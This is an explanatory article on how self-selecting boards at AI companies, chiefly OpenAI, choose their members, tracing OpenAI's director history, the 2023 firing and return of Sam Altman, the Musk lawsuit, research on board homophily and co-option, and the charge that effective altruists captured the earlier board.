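# Ideological Homogeneity and Faction Capture on Self-Selecting AI Company Boards

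## How some AI company boards choose their own members

A board of directors holds final authority over a corporation. The directors hire and fire the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, such as a merger, and have a legal duty to keep the corporation to its purpose. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect them. Shareholders who dislike how the board runs the company can vote in other directors or sell their shares to someone who will.

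A board is self-selecting, or self-perpetuating, when its sitting members choose the new ones and no shareholder or other outsider has a vote, so its first members can influence who serves years later. Some leading AI companies use this kind of selection. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sits under a nonprofit whose directors choose their own colleagues and successors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the company's board and choose their own successors.

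Critics have described OpenAI's board as captured, meaning controlled by one group for its own ends. Some say effective altruists, members of a charitable movement with strong views about the dangers of AI, controlled the board before November 2023. Others say allies of OpenAI's management have controlled it since.

### Why the directors elect each other

A nonprofit has no owners to elect its board. Some nonprofits have a membership that votes instead, and some combine methods. At the Open Source Endowment Foundation, for example, the members elect some directors and the board elects others. Where there is no separate membership, the directors fill the seats themselves.

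OpenAI took this form at the start. It had to register as a charity in California, so its founding papers are public, attached to its *INITIAL REGISTRATION FORM* (2017). Under the certificate of incorporation it filed in Delaware in December 2015, the nonprofit has no capital stock and no members. The bylaws of January 2016 do mention members, but this makes no practical difference because the members are the directors. A person becomes a member when elected to the board and stops being one immediately on leaving it.

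The members have "the exclusive right to elect any director" and to remove one. They hold elections once a year, decided by a majority of the votes of those present, and can remove a colleague at any time "with or without cause". Only they can amend the bylaws. Directors have no term limits and need no particular background, and no outsider has a role in proposing or approving candidates.

A few people can use these powers. A majority of the directors in office makes a quorum, and a majority of those present carries the vote, so on a board of seven, a meeting of four could elect or remove a director by three votes. A majority of all the members can also act by written consent, without a meeting or notice to the rest. This makes it easier to change the board by written consent than to do ordinary business that way, because the directors acting as a board need everyone's consent. The board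 can also remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause.

The core of the rule was still in force in 2023. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the board fired its chief executive that November, describes the same power of a majority to add or remove directors. The 2016 bylaws also capped the board at seven, but OpenAI had eight directors by the end of 2020, so they had either raised their own limit or ignored it.

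When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace any of them at any time. The Foundation held 26% of the shares when the deal closed, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors 47%. The owners of nearly three quarters of the company therefore have no part in appointing its board, and an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) limits OpenAI's ability to give their shares such a vote. *Our structure* also doesn't mention any outside electors for the Foundation's own directors.

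However, under bylaws from the same month, dismissing the chief executive takes two thirds of the business's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026).

### Shared belief, faction and capture

A board is ideologically homogeneous when most of its members share the beliefs that bear on its main decisions, whatever their professions or backgrounds. A general, a banker and a doctor can make up a homogeneous board if all of them think the company should grow as fast as it can. Viewpoint diversity is the opposite, a spread of beliefs on the questions the board must decide, and a mix of professions, sexes or ethnic groups does not guarantee it. People arguing about these boards often say "capture" when they have evidence only of homogeneity, which is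 a weaker condition. For example, most of the directors might think that advanced AI could kill a great many people, but they may have reached that view separately and may disagree about everything else.

Board members who share an opinion form a faction only if they also share a loyalty or belief from outside the board, strong enough that an observer could predict they will vote together. They might belong to the same movement, have a common funder or be longtime friends of the chief executive.

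The serious charge is faction capture, which means that one faction controls the board's decisions and future appointments and puts its own aims ahead of the board's duty. A director's biography can show a shared belief and may suggest a faction, but to establish capture, a critic has to show that the faction's aims conflicted with the directors' duty and that the board followed those aims anyway. This is hard to show at OpenAI, where the duty is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most work) "benefits all of humanity", because people with very different opinions sincerely think their own policy does that.

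An independent director meets a stated test of separation from management. The test usually concerns employment and money, not friendship or belief, so independent directors may still be friends or think alike. *Non-profit motives* counts three of OpenAI's six directors in early November 2023 as independent, and OpenAI described seven of its eight directors that way in 2026. Critics have accused both boards of capture.

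Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. It began around 2010 with questions such as which charities save the most lives per dollar. Many of its members now rank catastrophic risk from AI among the most important problems. The movement has no membership list, so people often disagree about who belongs to it. Its clearest link to OpenAI dates from 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

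### OpenAI's directors since 2015

No single official record covers the whole history. Through November 17, 2023, the table uses the count in Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Loeber compiled it the day after the firing from the nonprofit's tax filings, company posts and archived web pages. The March 2024 row follows OpenAI's own announcements. The last row starts with the eight names on OpenAI's structure page as of June 2026 and adds three later appointments, assuming none of the eight has left.

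| Date | Directors | Arrivals since the previous row | Departures since the previous row, with the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk (co-chairs) | Both, as founders | None |
| End of 2017 | Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Chris Clark, Holden Karnofsky, Ilya Sutskever | Clark (by end of 2016); Brockman, Karnofsky, Sutskever (2017) | None |
| End of 2021 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner, Shivon Zilis | Hoffman, D'Angelo, Sue Yoon, McCauley (2018); Zilis (2019 or 2020); Hurd, Toner (2021) | Musk (February 2018: potential conflicts of interest); Clark (about early 2018: none known); Yoon (November 2019: none known); Karnofsky (autumn 2021: his wife was helping to start Anthropic) |
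| End of January 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis | None | Hoffman (potential conflicts with his investments) |
| November 16, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | None | Zilis (March: none given); Hurd (July: his presidential campaign) |
| November 17, 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | None | Altman (not consistently candid with the board); Brockman (part of the same change of leadership) |
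| March 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Larry Summers | Taylor, Summers (November 2023); Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, and Altman again (March 2024) | McCauley, Sutskever, Toner (November 2023: the agreement for Altman's return) |
| December 2026 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Paul Christiano, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Nakasone, Kolter (2024); Ogunlesi (2025); Vélez, Vince (July 2026); Christiano (September 2026) | Simo (2025: became an OpenAI executive); Summers (November 2025: stepping back from public commitments) |

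The early records sometimes disagree. The form that California received in August 2017 lists Altman, Clark and Musk as directors but not Karnofsky, who Loeber says joined that March. The form also shows that Jonathan Levy, whose name appears in the 2016 tax filing, was secretary and treasurer and not a director, which settles one of Loeber's doubts. A company post from March 2019 names Zilis as a director, but the tax filing for that year still lists Yoon, and Zilis does not appear until the filing for 2020.

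The stated reasons for leaving the board may also be unreliable. OpenAI said Musk left to avoid conflicts of interest, but journalists reported that he had tried and failed to take control. Hoffman also cited conflicts of interest, but a comment beneath Loeber's essay refers to a Semafor story saying Altman forced Hoffman out.

Between January and July 2023 the board shrank from nine people to six and elected nobody. Under the bylaws the members "may" fill a vacancy, and no one else can, so the board shrinks when directors leave and the remaining members can't agree on replacements. The smaller size mattered in November because four votes are a majority of six but not of nine. Loeber thinks the firing would have been less likely had even one of the three departed directors still been there. But four is also a majority of seven, so one extra director would have had to change somebody's mind.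 Two could have blocked the vote without changing anyone's mind, provided everyone took part.

The newest directors have quite different backgrounds, and the current board does not look uniform, at least on the risk of losing control over AI. Vélez founded and runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince heads the bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that both joined the boards of the Foundation and the business, and reads their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing. Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), joined only the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% over the next year and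 15% over three years.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner met without Brockman and removed Altman as chief executive and director. Minutes later they removed Brockman from the board too, and he resigned from the company that day. The four directors said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but their motives are still disputed. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement under which Altman would return as chief executive, initially without a board seat, and D'Angelo would stay on the board with two new members, Taylor and Summers. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-journal article on AI startups by Fan and Nguyen, describes the outcome as "a return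 to power for leadership".

The election rule shaped that bargain because employees, investors and Microsoft could pressure the directors but had no vote. The directors they wanted to remove therefore had a say in who replaced them.

### Musk v. Altman

Much of what outsiders now know about the board comes from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared vision of a nonprofit that would guide AI for the good of humanity. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control. His November 2024 complaint had 26 claims. He dropped the fraud claims just before trial, and according to Fortune (2026), only two claims went forward.

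The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ran for three weeks in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On May 18, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline (The Decoder, 2026). They made no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity or whether a faction had ever run its board.

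The case left behind sworn testimony and hundreds of exhibits, including the emails, texts and diary entries that Semafor called embarrassing. The new rule for firing the chief executive came to light through an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Witnesses under oath risk a penalty for lying and have to face the other side's lawyers, so this material is better evidence than most of the anonymous briefings of 2023. Still, each side chose its exhibits to win, and because the case was decided on a question of deadlines, no court has ruled on whose account of the board to believe.

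Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling from that court had come to light by early December 2026. Part of the original case is also unfinished. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and any others without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Federal appeals normally have to wait for a final judgment, which may partly explain the lack of a ruling. Musk's companies also have a separate antitrust suit against OpenAI, over the chatbot market rather than the board. It goes before a jury in Texas in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters.

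## Why boards that pick themselves tend to think alike

A self-selecting board can end up with a single outlook even if nobody plans it. The founders appoint people they know, those people recommend others they know, and nobody outside the board has a vote on who joins. A faction that wants control can also use the power to appoint members deliberately. Both accusations against OpenAI's board rest partly on who knew whom, so it helps to know how much similarity ordinary recruiting produces by itself.

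### How the seats fill

Founders usually recruit their first directors from people who already trust them, because a new organisation has no reputation and a board seat brings work and legal duties. At the end of 2017, four of OpenAI's six directors had helped found the organisation.

Sitting directors recommend people from their own networks. Sociologists use "homophily" for the tendency to associate with, and recommend, people like oneself. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling warn in *Director Appointments* that homophily can cause a board to miss some risks and opportunities.

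Boards also have good reasons to appoint acquaintances. Someone who has worked with a candidate knows things that a CV leaves out, and a bad director is hard to remove. One experienced director told Cai and colleagues that a board can dismiss a consultant whose expertise disappoints but doesn't have that flexibility with a fellow director. This reason is weaker at OpenAI, at least on paper, because a majority can remove any director without cause. Search firms only partly widen the field. An executive at one firm told the same researchers that boards use their own networks to check the firm's candidates, and that search firms keep those networks in mind when they propose names.

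The chief executive often has a say too. In listed companies, chief executives at least approve the list of nominees, according to *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014). At OpenAI, Altman had a vote on new directors. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss has a reason to prefer sympathetic members.

A large donor may also get a board seat, as happened at OpenAI in 2017. The donor's outlook can differ from the founders', so the board may become more mixed at first. It becomes less mixed if the donor's representative then recommends others from the same circle.

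Departures can make a board think alike as much as appointments can. A director who keeps losing votes has little reason to stay, and a majority with the power to remove members can force dissenters out sooner. Between 2004 and 2006, 166 directors of listed American companies publicly resigned over disputes, according to earlier research cited in *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020). The paper notes that a public resignation can damage a director's career, so many other unhappy directors probably left quietly or blamed a busy schedule.

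### An illustration with seven seats

A small model shows how much each of these habits matters. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for OpenAI or any other company.

Suppose a board has n members and a share x of them hold the founders' view. A randomly picked member leaves. With probability h, the successor comes from the circle of a randomly picked incumbent and shares that incumbent's view. Otherwise the board searches a wider pool, in which a share p of the candidates hold the founders' view.

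The departing member held the founders' view with probability x. The successor holds it with probability hx + (1 − h)p. The difference between the two, divided by the number of seats, is the expected change in x from one replacement:

(1 − h)(p − x)/n

The board's mix of opinion therefore drifts towards that of the wider candidate pool, though referrals slow the drift. For example, a board of seven might start out unanimous and recruit from a pool in which one candidate in five agrees with the founders.

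| Chance that a successor comes from an incumbent's circle (h) | Expected share holding the founders' view after ten replacements | Replacements until the expected share falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Never |

If directors serve seven years on average, a board of seven makes about one replacement a year. With open searches, the founders' view would lose its majority within a decade. With h at 0.8, that would take about 33 years, which is longer than most technology companies last.

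Unless referral is total (h = 1), it only delays the decline of the founders' view when it acts alone. Even when h is 0.8, that view eventually falls to a fifth of the seats on average. When h is 1, its expected share stays where it began, but a mixed board eventually becomes unanimous, because chance removes the last holder of one view and nobody from outside can bring it back. A board that begins with four of its seven members on one side has a four in seven chance of becoming unanimous for that side.

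The founders' view holds more seats in the long run if dissenters leave sooner. Suppose a member who rejects that view is twice as likely to be the next to leave. With open searches, the view's share of seats then settles at about 31%, up from 20%. With h at 0.8, it settles at about two thirds, even though four out of five people in the pool reject the view. When dissenters leave early, they open extra seats, and referrals fill most of those with people who agree with the remaining members. So a board could stay lopsided indefinitely even if no one votes for a candidate because of their opinions.

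Deliberate control has an even stronger effect. If a majority always appoints like-minded people, its share of seats never falls, and it rises whenever a dissenter leaves. But a bare majority can lose control if a member dies suddenly. If a faction holds four of seven seats and one of its members dies, the remaining six directors split three to three, and neither side can elect anyone alone. A retiring member can avoid this by voting on the successor before leaving, but a faction needs five seats to keep its majority after a sudden loss.

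The model leaves out pressure from employees, investors and the press. In November 2023, three of OpenAI's four remaining directors left under a single agreement, which random departures would be unlikely to produce. The model also assumes that people recommended by a director always share that director's view, which is surely too strong.

### Clubs that elect their own members

Economists have studied the same problem assuming that members think ahead. They ask how a member should vote on a candidate who, if admitted, will vote on later candidates.

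The model in *Corporate Board Dynamics* (Schmeiser, 2009) is the closest match to a company board. It divides directors into insiders, who have financial ties to the company, and outsiders, who don't. In each period, the directors choose between one inside and one outside candidate by majority vote, and then one sitting member leaves at random. Insiders may gain privately from lax supervision of management, while outsiders want the company supervised.

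Schmeiser solves a three-seat version exactly, assuming that the insiders' private gain is large and that inside candidates bring a fixed extra benefit. Once the board has two insiders, every vacancy goes to another insider, so insiders keep the majority forever. In each period there is a one in three chance that the lone outsider retires, so the board becomes all insiders after three periods on average.

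An outsider majority is less secure. If an inside candidate is talented enough, outsiders will appoint that person even at the risk of losing control, because they benefit from the talent now and may retire before the harm comes. If inside candidates are always that attractive, insiders eventually control the board completely, whatever its starting makeup. If they are less attractive, the outsiders stop at one insider, and the board has one about three quarters of the time and none the rest.

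The split in this model is over money, but the reasoning also applies fairly well to splits over belief. A majority that cares a great deal about who controls the board will keep control, but one that judges each candidate on individual merit can gradually lose it without meaning to.

*Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models a much simpler club. The founders and candidates are fixed, nobody leaves, and one member's vote is enough to admit a candidate. Each member wants to spend as many rounds as possible with friends and as few as possible with enemies, where an enemy is anyone the member would rather not have in the club. If there is only one round, members can simply vote for their friends, but with more rounds, a member may delay voting for a friend because the friend might then vote in enemies.

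One of their examples has a stranger result. A founder likes five candidates, and each of those five likes one further person, different in each case. The second five all like a candidate called D, and D likes only E. The founder dislikes the second five, D and E. The club lasts four rounds.

If the founder admits only the five friends at the start, they bring in their own friends in the second round. The five friends dislike D, but they know the newcomers will keep D out until the last round for fear that D would bring in E. The founder can do better by also admitting E at the start. The newcomers would then have no reason to delay inviting D, so the five friends wait until the last round to invite anyone. If each round with a friend counts as one point and each round with an enemy as minus one, the founder scores about 11 by admitting E at the start and about 4 otherwise.

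Real boards are rarely this intricate, and OpenAI's rules require a majority for each appointment. But the example shows why it is risky to guess a faction's plans from one appointment, since the faction may seat an apparent opponent because of how it expects others to react.

Another result from the same paper applies more directly to movements and close professional circles. If friends of friends are always friends, the founders can admit all their friends at once, because none of those friends will bring in anyone unwelcome. A close-knit group can therefore expand its presence without losing its character, while a loose set of acquaintances has to worry about whom each new member will invite.

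Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied clubs under more general rules. In their work, members may refuse a change that most of them would like, because it would give votes to people who would then make further changes the present members don't want. A board might turn down an excellent candidate for the same reason.

A reasonable argument for giving incumbents some of this power is that boards whose members disagree can deadlock. In a survey that Donaldson and colleagues cite, 67% of directors said their board had been unable to decide some issues, and 30% had experienced a dispute that threatened the company's survival. In their model, directors sometimes vote down a policy that all of them think is an improvement, because each fears the others will like it too much to replace it later with something that director prefers. A board can therefore keep a bad chief executive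 even though every director would like to replace them.

A director who expects to appoint allies and later be in the majority has less reason to block a good decision today. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that shareholders do best by giving incumbents just enough power over appointments to prevent deadlock. Incumbents with full control can fill the whole board with people who share their biases. Incumbents on a self-selecting board have full control, so the argument supports giving them some influence but doesn't support OpenAI's arrangement.

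### Who gets onto the boards of large companies

Most field evidence on recruitment comes from listed American companies, where researchers can collect thousands of appointments. In the largest study of prior ties, Cai and colleagues examined 9,923 appointments between 2003 and 2014. They used BoardEx, a database of directors' careers, to see which new directors already had a professional link to the board. The link could be direct, meaning the new director had worked at the same firm as a sitting director, or indirect, through one other person.

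About 69% of the new directors had a direct or indirect link to the board they joined, while only about 13% of the people in the database had such a link to a typical board. For direct links alone, the figures were 29% and just over 0.4%. Among the large American firms in the S&P 500 index, 90.3% of the new directors came from the board's network. The vast majority of the links were professional. Only 7% of the new directors had an educational link to a sitting director and 2% a social one, though directors may be less willing to list their clubs than their jobs.

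These percentages exaggerate the advantage of knowing someone. Most people in the database would never be serious candidates for a given seat, perhaps because they live far away or know nothing about the industry. Cai and colleagues therefore also compared each new director with people who joined the boards of similar companies in the same metropolitan area at around the same time. In that comparison, a connection raised a candidate's odds of appointment by 64%, whereas the raw figures imply that it made them about 15 times as high. Much of the gap seems to arise because people who are suitable for boards tend to know each other, but 64% is still a large advantage.

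Connections between directors don't prove conformity. A prior working relationship raised the odds that an all-male board would appoint a woman by 32%, that a board would appoint someone with a skill it lacked by 30%, and that it would appoint someone from a different industry by 56%. Boards may be more willing to appoint an unfamiliar kind of person when a colleague can vouch for them. The study found support for the idea that connections build trust and help a board coordinate, but only some evidence that homophily does harm.

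Investors also reacted differently to different kinds of connection. When a complex firm appointed a connected director, its share price rose by 1.5% more, according to *Director Appointments*, a summary from Drexel LeBow, the business school where two of the authors work. When the connection was with the chief executive, the price fell and the new director later received fewer votes. These reactions reflect how investors expect an appointment to affect the value of their shares, which may be a poor guide to whether a director will serve a charitable mission.

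Although 69% of new directors had connections, it would be a mistake to set h at 0.69 in the seven-seat illustration, because a connected newcomer may disagree with everybody. If half of the connected newcomers share their recommender's view and the other half are no different from the wider pool, the founders' view would hold about 50% of the seats after ten replacements, compared with 37% under open searches. The effect of referral depends heavily on the share of connected newcomers who agree with their recommender. Cai and colleagues did not measure that share, so one-half is a guess.

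#### The chief executive's influence

New directors seem to resemble whichever has more power, the chief executive or the existing board. Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, found that new directors tended to be demographically similar to the chief executive when the chief executive was stronger than the board, and to the existing directors when the board was stronger. Chief executives also tended to be paid more when they were more similar to the board. Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Who Shall Succeed?*, found that powerful boards were more likely to replace a chief executive with somebody closer to their own profile.

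This fits the dispute over OpenAI quite well, since one side says the board picked people from its own circle and the other says it came to reflect the chief executive's circle. But Westphal and Zajac measured demographic similarity, not shared beliefs.

*CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) uses American data from 1994 to 1996 to examine chief executives' formal role in choosing directors. Many companies have a nominating committee, a small group of directors who propose candidates. Companies where the chief executive sat on this committee, or where there was no committee, appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with conflicts of interest than other companies did. When they did appoint an independent director, the share price reacted less favourably. Investors apparently doubted that a director who passed the formal test of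 independence but owed the seat partly to the chief executive would be as demanding as other independent directors.

These data are old, and the rules have changed. In 2003 the main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors, and the New York Stock Exchange required a nominating committee made up entirely of them, so the chief executive of a company listed there can no longer sit on that committee. The exchanges' rules do not apply to private nonprofits.

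Coles and colleagues tested whether chief executives influence board appointments even when directors are formally independent. They called a director "co-opted" if the director joined the board after the chief executive took office, and calculated the co-opted share of boards in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of a board's directors counted as independent, but 47% were co-opted.

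In the same study, poor share returns made the chief executive's dismissal noticeably more likely on a board with average co-option. When co-option rose by one standard deviation, or 32 percentage points, this link weakened by almost two thirds. On a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared. The share of independent directors explained little of the pattern. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors, while those already on the board seemed to do the supervising.

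To help separate cause from effect, the study compared each company with itself over time. It also used the exchanges' new rules as a natural experiment, because companies that had to find more independent directors also ended up with more directors who had joined after the chief executive. The results mostly held.

One weakness is that the researchers rarely knew whether a chief executive had resigned or been dismissed, so they counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced. Their main regressions also associate higher co-option with more of these departures overall, not fewer. Co-opted boards may still dismiss chief executives, but the study found that dismissal follows performance less closely on those boards.

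Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether co-option is bad for a company. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, found that co-opted boards adopt more takeover defences, which protect managers from discipline by outsiders, and pay managers more. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more innovation. The proposed explanation is that managers take useful risks when they are less likely to lose their jobs over a failure. Both findings are consistent with co-opted directors being loyal to managers.

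### From listed companies to AI developers

Boards of listed companies are closer to self-selecting than their formal rules suggest, because shareholders vote but seldom have a choice of candidates. Only four of the 13,384 director elections in an earlier study cited by Cai and colleagues were contested. In 2009, 93 directors at 50 companies received less than half of the votes, and all of them kept their seats. Evidence about how these boards recruit is therefore relevant to OpenAI, where the incumbent directors' choice is final in law as well as in practice.

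However, listed companies have some protection that the OpenAI Foundation lacks. A hostile bidder can buy the shares and replace the board, and anyone can see from a falling share price that something is wrong. Nobody can buy control of a nonprofit this way, and its mission has no daily price. The habits these studies describe would probably go further on a board without such checks, though the studies can't show by how much.

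AI companies also have a smaller pool of candidates. Few people understand the technology well enough to supervise a leading developer, and many of them have worked together or had the same funders. Even an open search might produce a one-sided board if it were limited to, say, specialists in catastrophic risk or technology investors. In the illustration, p would then be high, so reducing referrals would make little difference and the board would have to recruit from a different pool.

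Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, is a measure from research on listed companies that can both help and mislead when applied to OpenAI. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Of the six directors in office just before he was fired, only Toner had joined after that, so the co-opted share was 17%, about one standard deviation below the average that Coles and colleagues found. In December 2026, nine of the eleven directors, all but Altman and D'Angelo, had joined since he became chief executive. That share was 82%, about one standard deviation above the average. One would expect such a rise if a chief executive had gained more control over the board.

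But the measure records only when directors arrived. Toner, the only co-opted director in 2023, voted to dismiss Altman. Taylor joined through a bargain with the directors who had just dismissed Altman, yet he counts as co-opted just as he would if Altman had appointed him. Christiano also counts as co-opted, despite having warned publicly about losing control over AI. On a board of eleven, details like these matter more than an average across 1,500 companies.

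None of the large studies asked directors what they believed. Cai and colleagues recorded shared workplaces, Westphal and Zajac recorded demographic similarity, Shivdasani and Yermack recorded formal roles and conflicts, and Coles and colleagues recorded dates. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, mentions shared beliefs and vision as one explanation for co-opted directors' loyalty, but this is not a measurement of what they believe.

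Party registration and political donations are closer measures of ideology, and some researchers use them to study directors, but they would miss most of what divides an AI company's board. Two directors may agree or completely disagree about whether a new model is safe to release, regardless of whether they vote for the same party. Finding out if they share a view on that question requires looking at what they have written, what they have said under oath and how they have voted as directors.

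## The charge that effective altruists captured OpenAI's earlier board

Some people at OpenAI blamed effective altruism for trouble on the board even before the board fired Sam Altman. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives discussing Helen Toner in a Slack channel wrote that the company needed to shed its associations with the movement. Ilya Sutskever was in the channel and saw this shortly before the vote to fire Altman. The connection had become embarrassing because a jury had just convicted the movement's most famous follower, Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX, of fraud. Publicly, an OpenAI spokesman said that "none of our board members are effective altruists," according to The Daily Beast.

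### The accusers and their case

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, made the best-known accusation in an opinion piece for The Information around November 20, 2023. He wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and their misapplication of it, could have delayed enormous benefits from AI, such as free doctors for everyone. In December he told Fortune (2023) that the directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, used the phrase "EA, decel, AI safety coup" in a statement covered by Fortune (2023). "Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down.

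Khosla had money at stake, and he thinks the danger from sentient AI is barely worth discussing. Much of his complaint is therefore that the directors were wrong about that danger, which is a different charge from serving somebody else's interests.

Loeber made a more careful argument about independence. He thought it inappropriate for two of six directors to be so closely tied to one ideological organisation that their votes were predictable. But he said he was not accusing anyone of acting on a conflict of interest.

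The accusers' combined case is stronger than the case any one of them made. In 2017 a funder with firm views about AI risk gave OpenAI $30 million and got a board seat so that it could influence how OpenAI handled safety. When the funder's representative left the board, one of the funder's former employees joined at about the same time. Another director helped to govern a central effective altruist charity. As other directors left in 2023, these two women went from holding two of nine seats to two of six, and they then cast half the votes that removed a very successful chief executive. Within two days of his removal, the board was on a call about merging with a rival co-founded by the wife and brother-in-law of the funder's former representative. One of the two women also told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The case doesn't require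 a conspiracy, because people who take their idea of doing good from the same movement may reach the same decision without instructions.

### The 2017 grant and the seat that came with it

The grant is the best documented tie because Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons. It recommended $10 million a year for three years and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the benefits of a partnership with OpenAI. On the board, Holden Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and good basic research.

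The accusers are right that Open Philanthropy wanted influence, but it did not hide this. OpenAI had approached it first to ask about money for safety research, and OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before it went online. The grant gave Karnofsky one vote on a board that had six members by the end of the year.

Open Philanthropy also described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", including in their concern about the risks of advanced AI. The two organisations had earlier disagreed about whether spreading AI widely would make it safer, and Open Philanthropy expected more disagreements. A movement has little need to capture an organisation whose leaders already share its main concern. But if those leaders change their minds as the company grows, a board seat the movement obtained earlier matters more.

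Loeber called the seat "bought-and-paid-for" and thought it appeared permanent, but the published terms don't support the claim that it was permanent. Open Philanthropy planned a fuller review at the end of the three years to decide whether to renew its support, and its announcement gave no right to the seat after that. A reader commented on Loeber's essay that the seat deal ran for only three years and had long since expired. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Open Philanthropy had received the seat "for a few years".

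A three-year period starting in March 2017 would have ended in March 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until autumn 2021. Unless there was an unpublished extension, he held the seat for the last year and a half because his colleagues were content to keep him.

### Did Toner inherit the seat?

Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. She then studied Chinese AI in Beijing and later became director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment to the board on September 8, 2021. Between October and November, OpenAI removed Karnofsky from the list of directors on its website and added her.

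Loeber inferred from these dates and their shared employer that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take his seat. Karnofsky may well have recommended her, but he could not appoint her alone. She needed a majority, and if all nine sitting directors voted, at least three of the five votes she needed came from people with no known post in the movement. Greg Brockman, who lost his own board seat in the November 2023 vote, publicly praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI".

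That praise weakens the accusation, because OpenAI's leaders chose Toner partly for the concerns that critics later treated as evidence of an outside loyalty. But her defenders can't claim she was a neutral outsider on AI risk, since her views on it were a reason for her appointment.

### McCauley, GovAI and the family link to Anthropic

Tasha McCauley had the closest formal tie to effective altruism of any OpenAI director in 2023. According to The Daily Beast, she sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's denial, although a person can help run a charity without calling herself an effective altruist.

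Loeber looked for an account of how she came to join OpenAI's board in 2018 and found none, though he believed she was meant to be an independent director. The idea that the movement put her there is therefore a guess.

McCauley and Toner also served together on the advisory board of a research organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Loeber counted six people on that board, including a current employee of Open Philanthropy and GovAI's founder, and wrote that most of GovAI's money had come from Open Philanthropy. These facts show that the two women knew each other and moved in the same professional circle. Loeber inferred from this that they were "predictably aligned in their voting", but he cited no earlier vote in which they had sided together against the rest of OpenAI's board. Another reader of his essay asked who had decided that GovAI was "highly ideological". GovAI's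 subject is close to what OpenAI's directors had to supervise, so a board looking for expertise might have recruited from it anyway.

The link to Anthropic was through Karnofsky's family. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. The Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic. Karnofsky, who was by then married to Daniela, gave this as his reason for leaving OpenAI's board.

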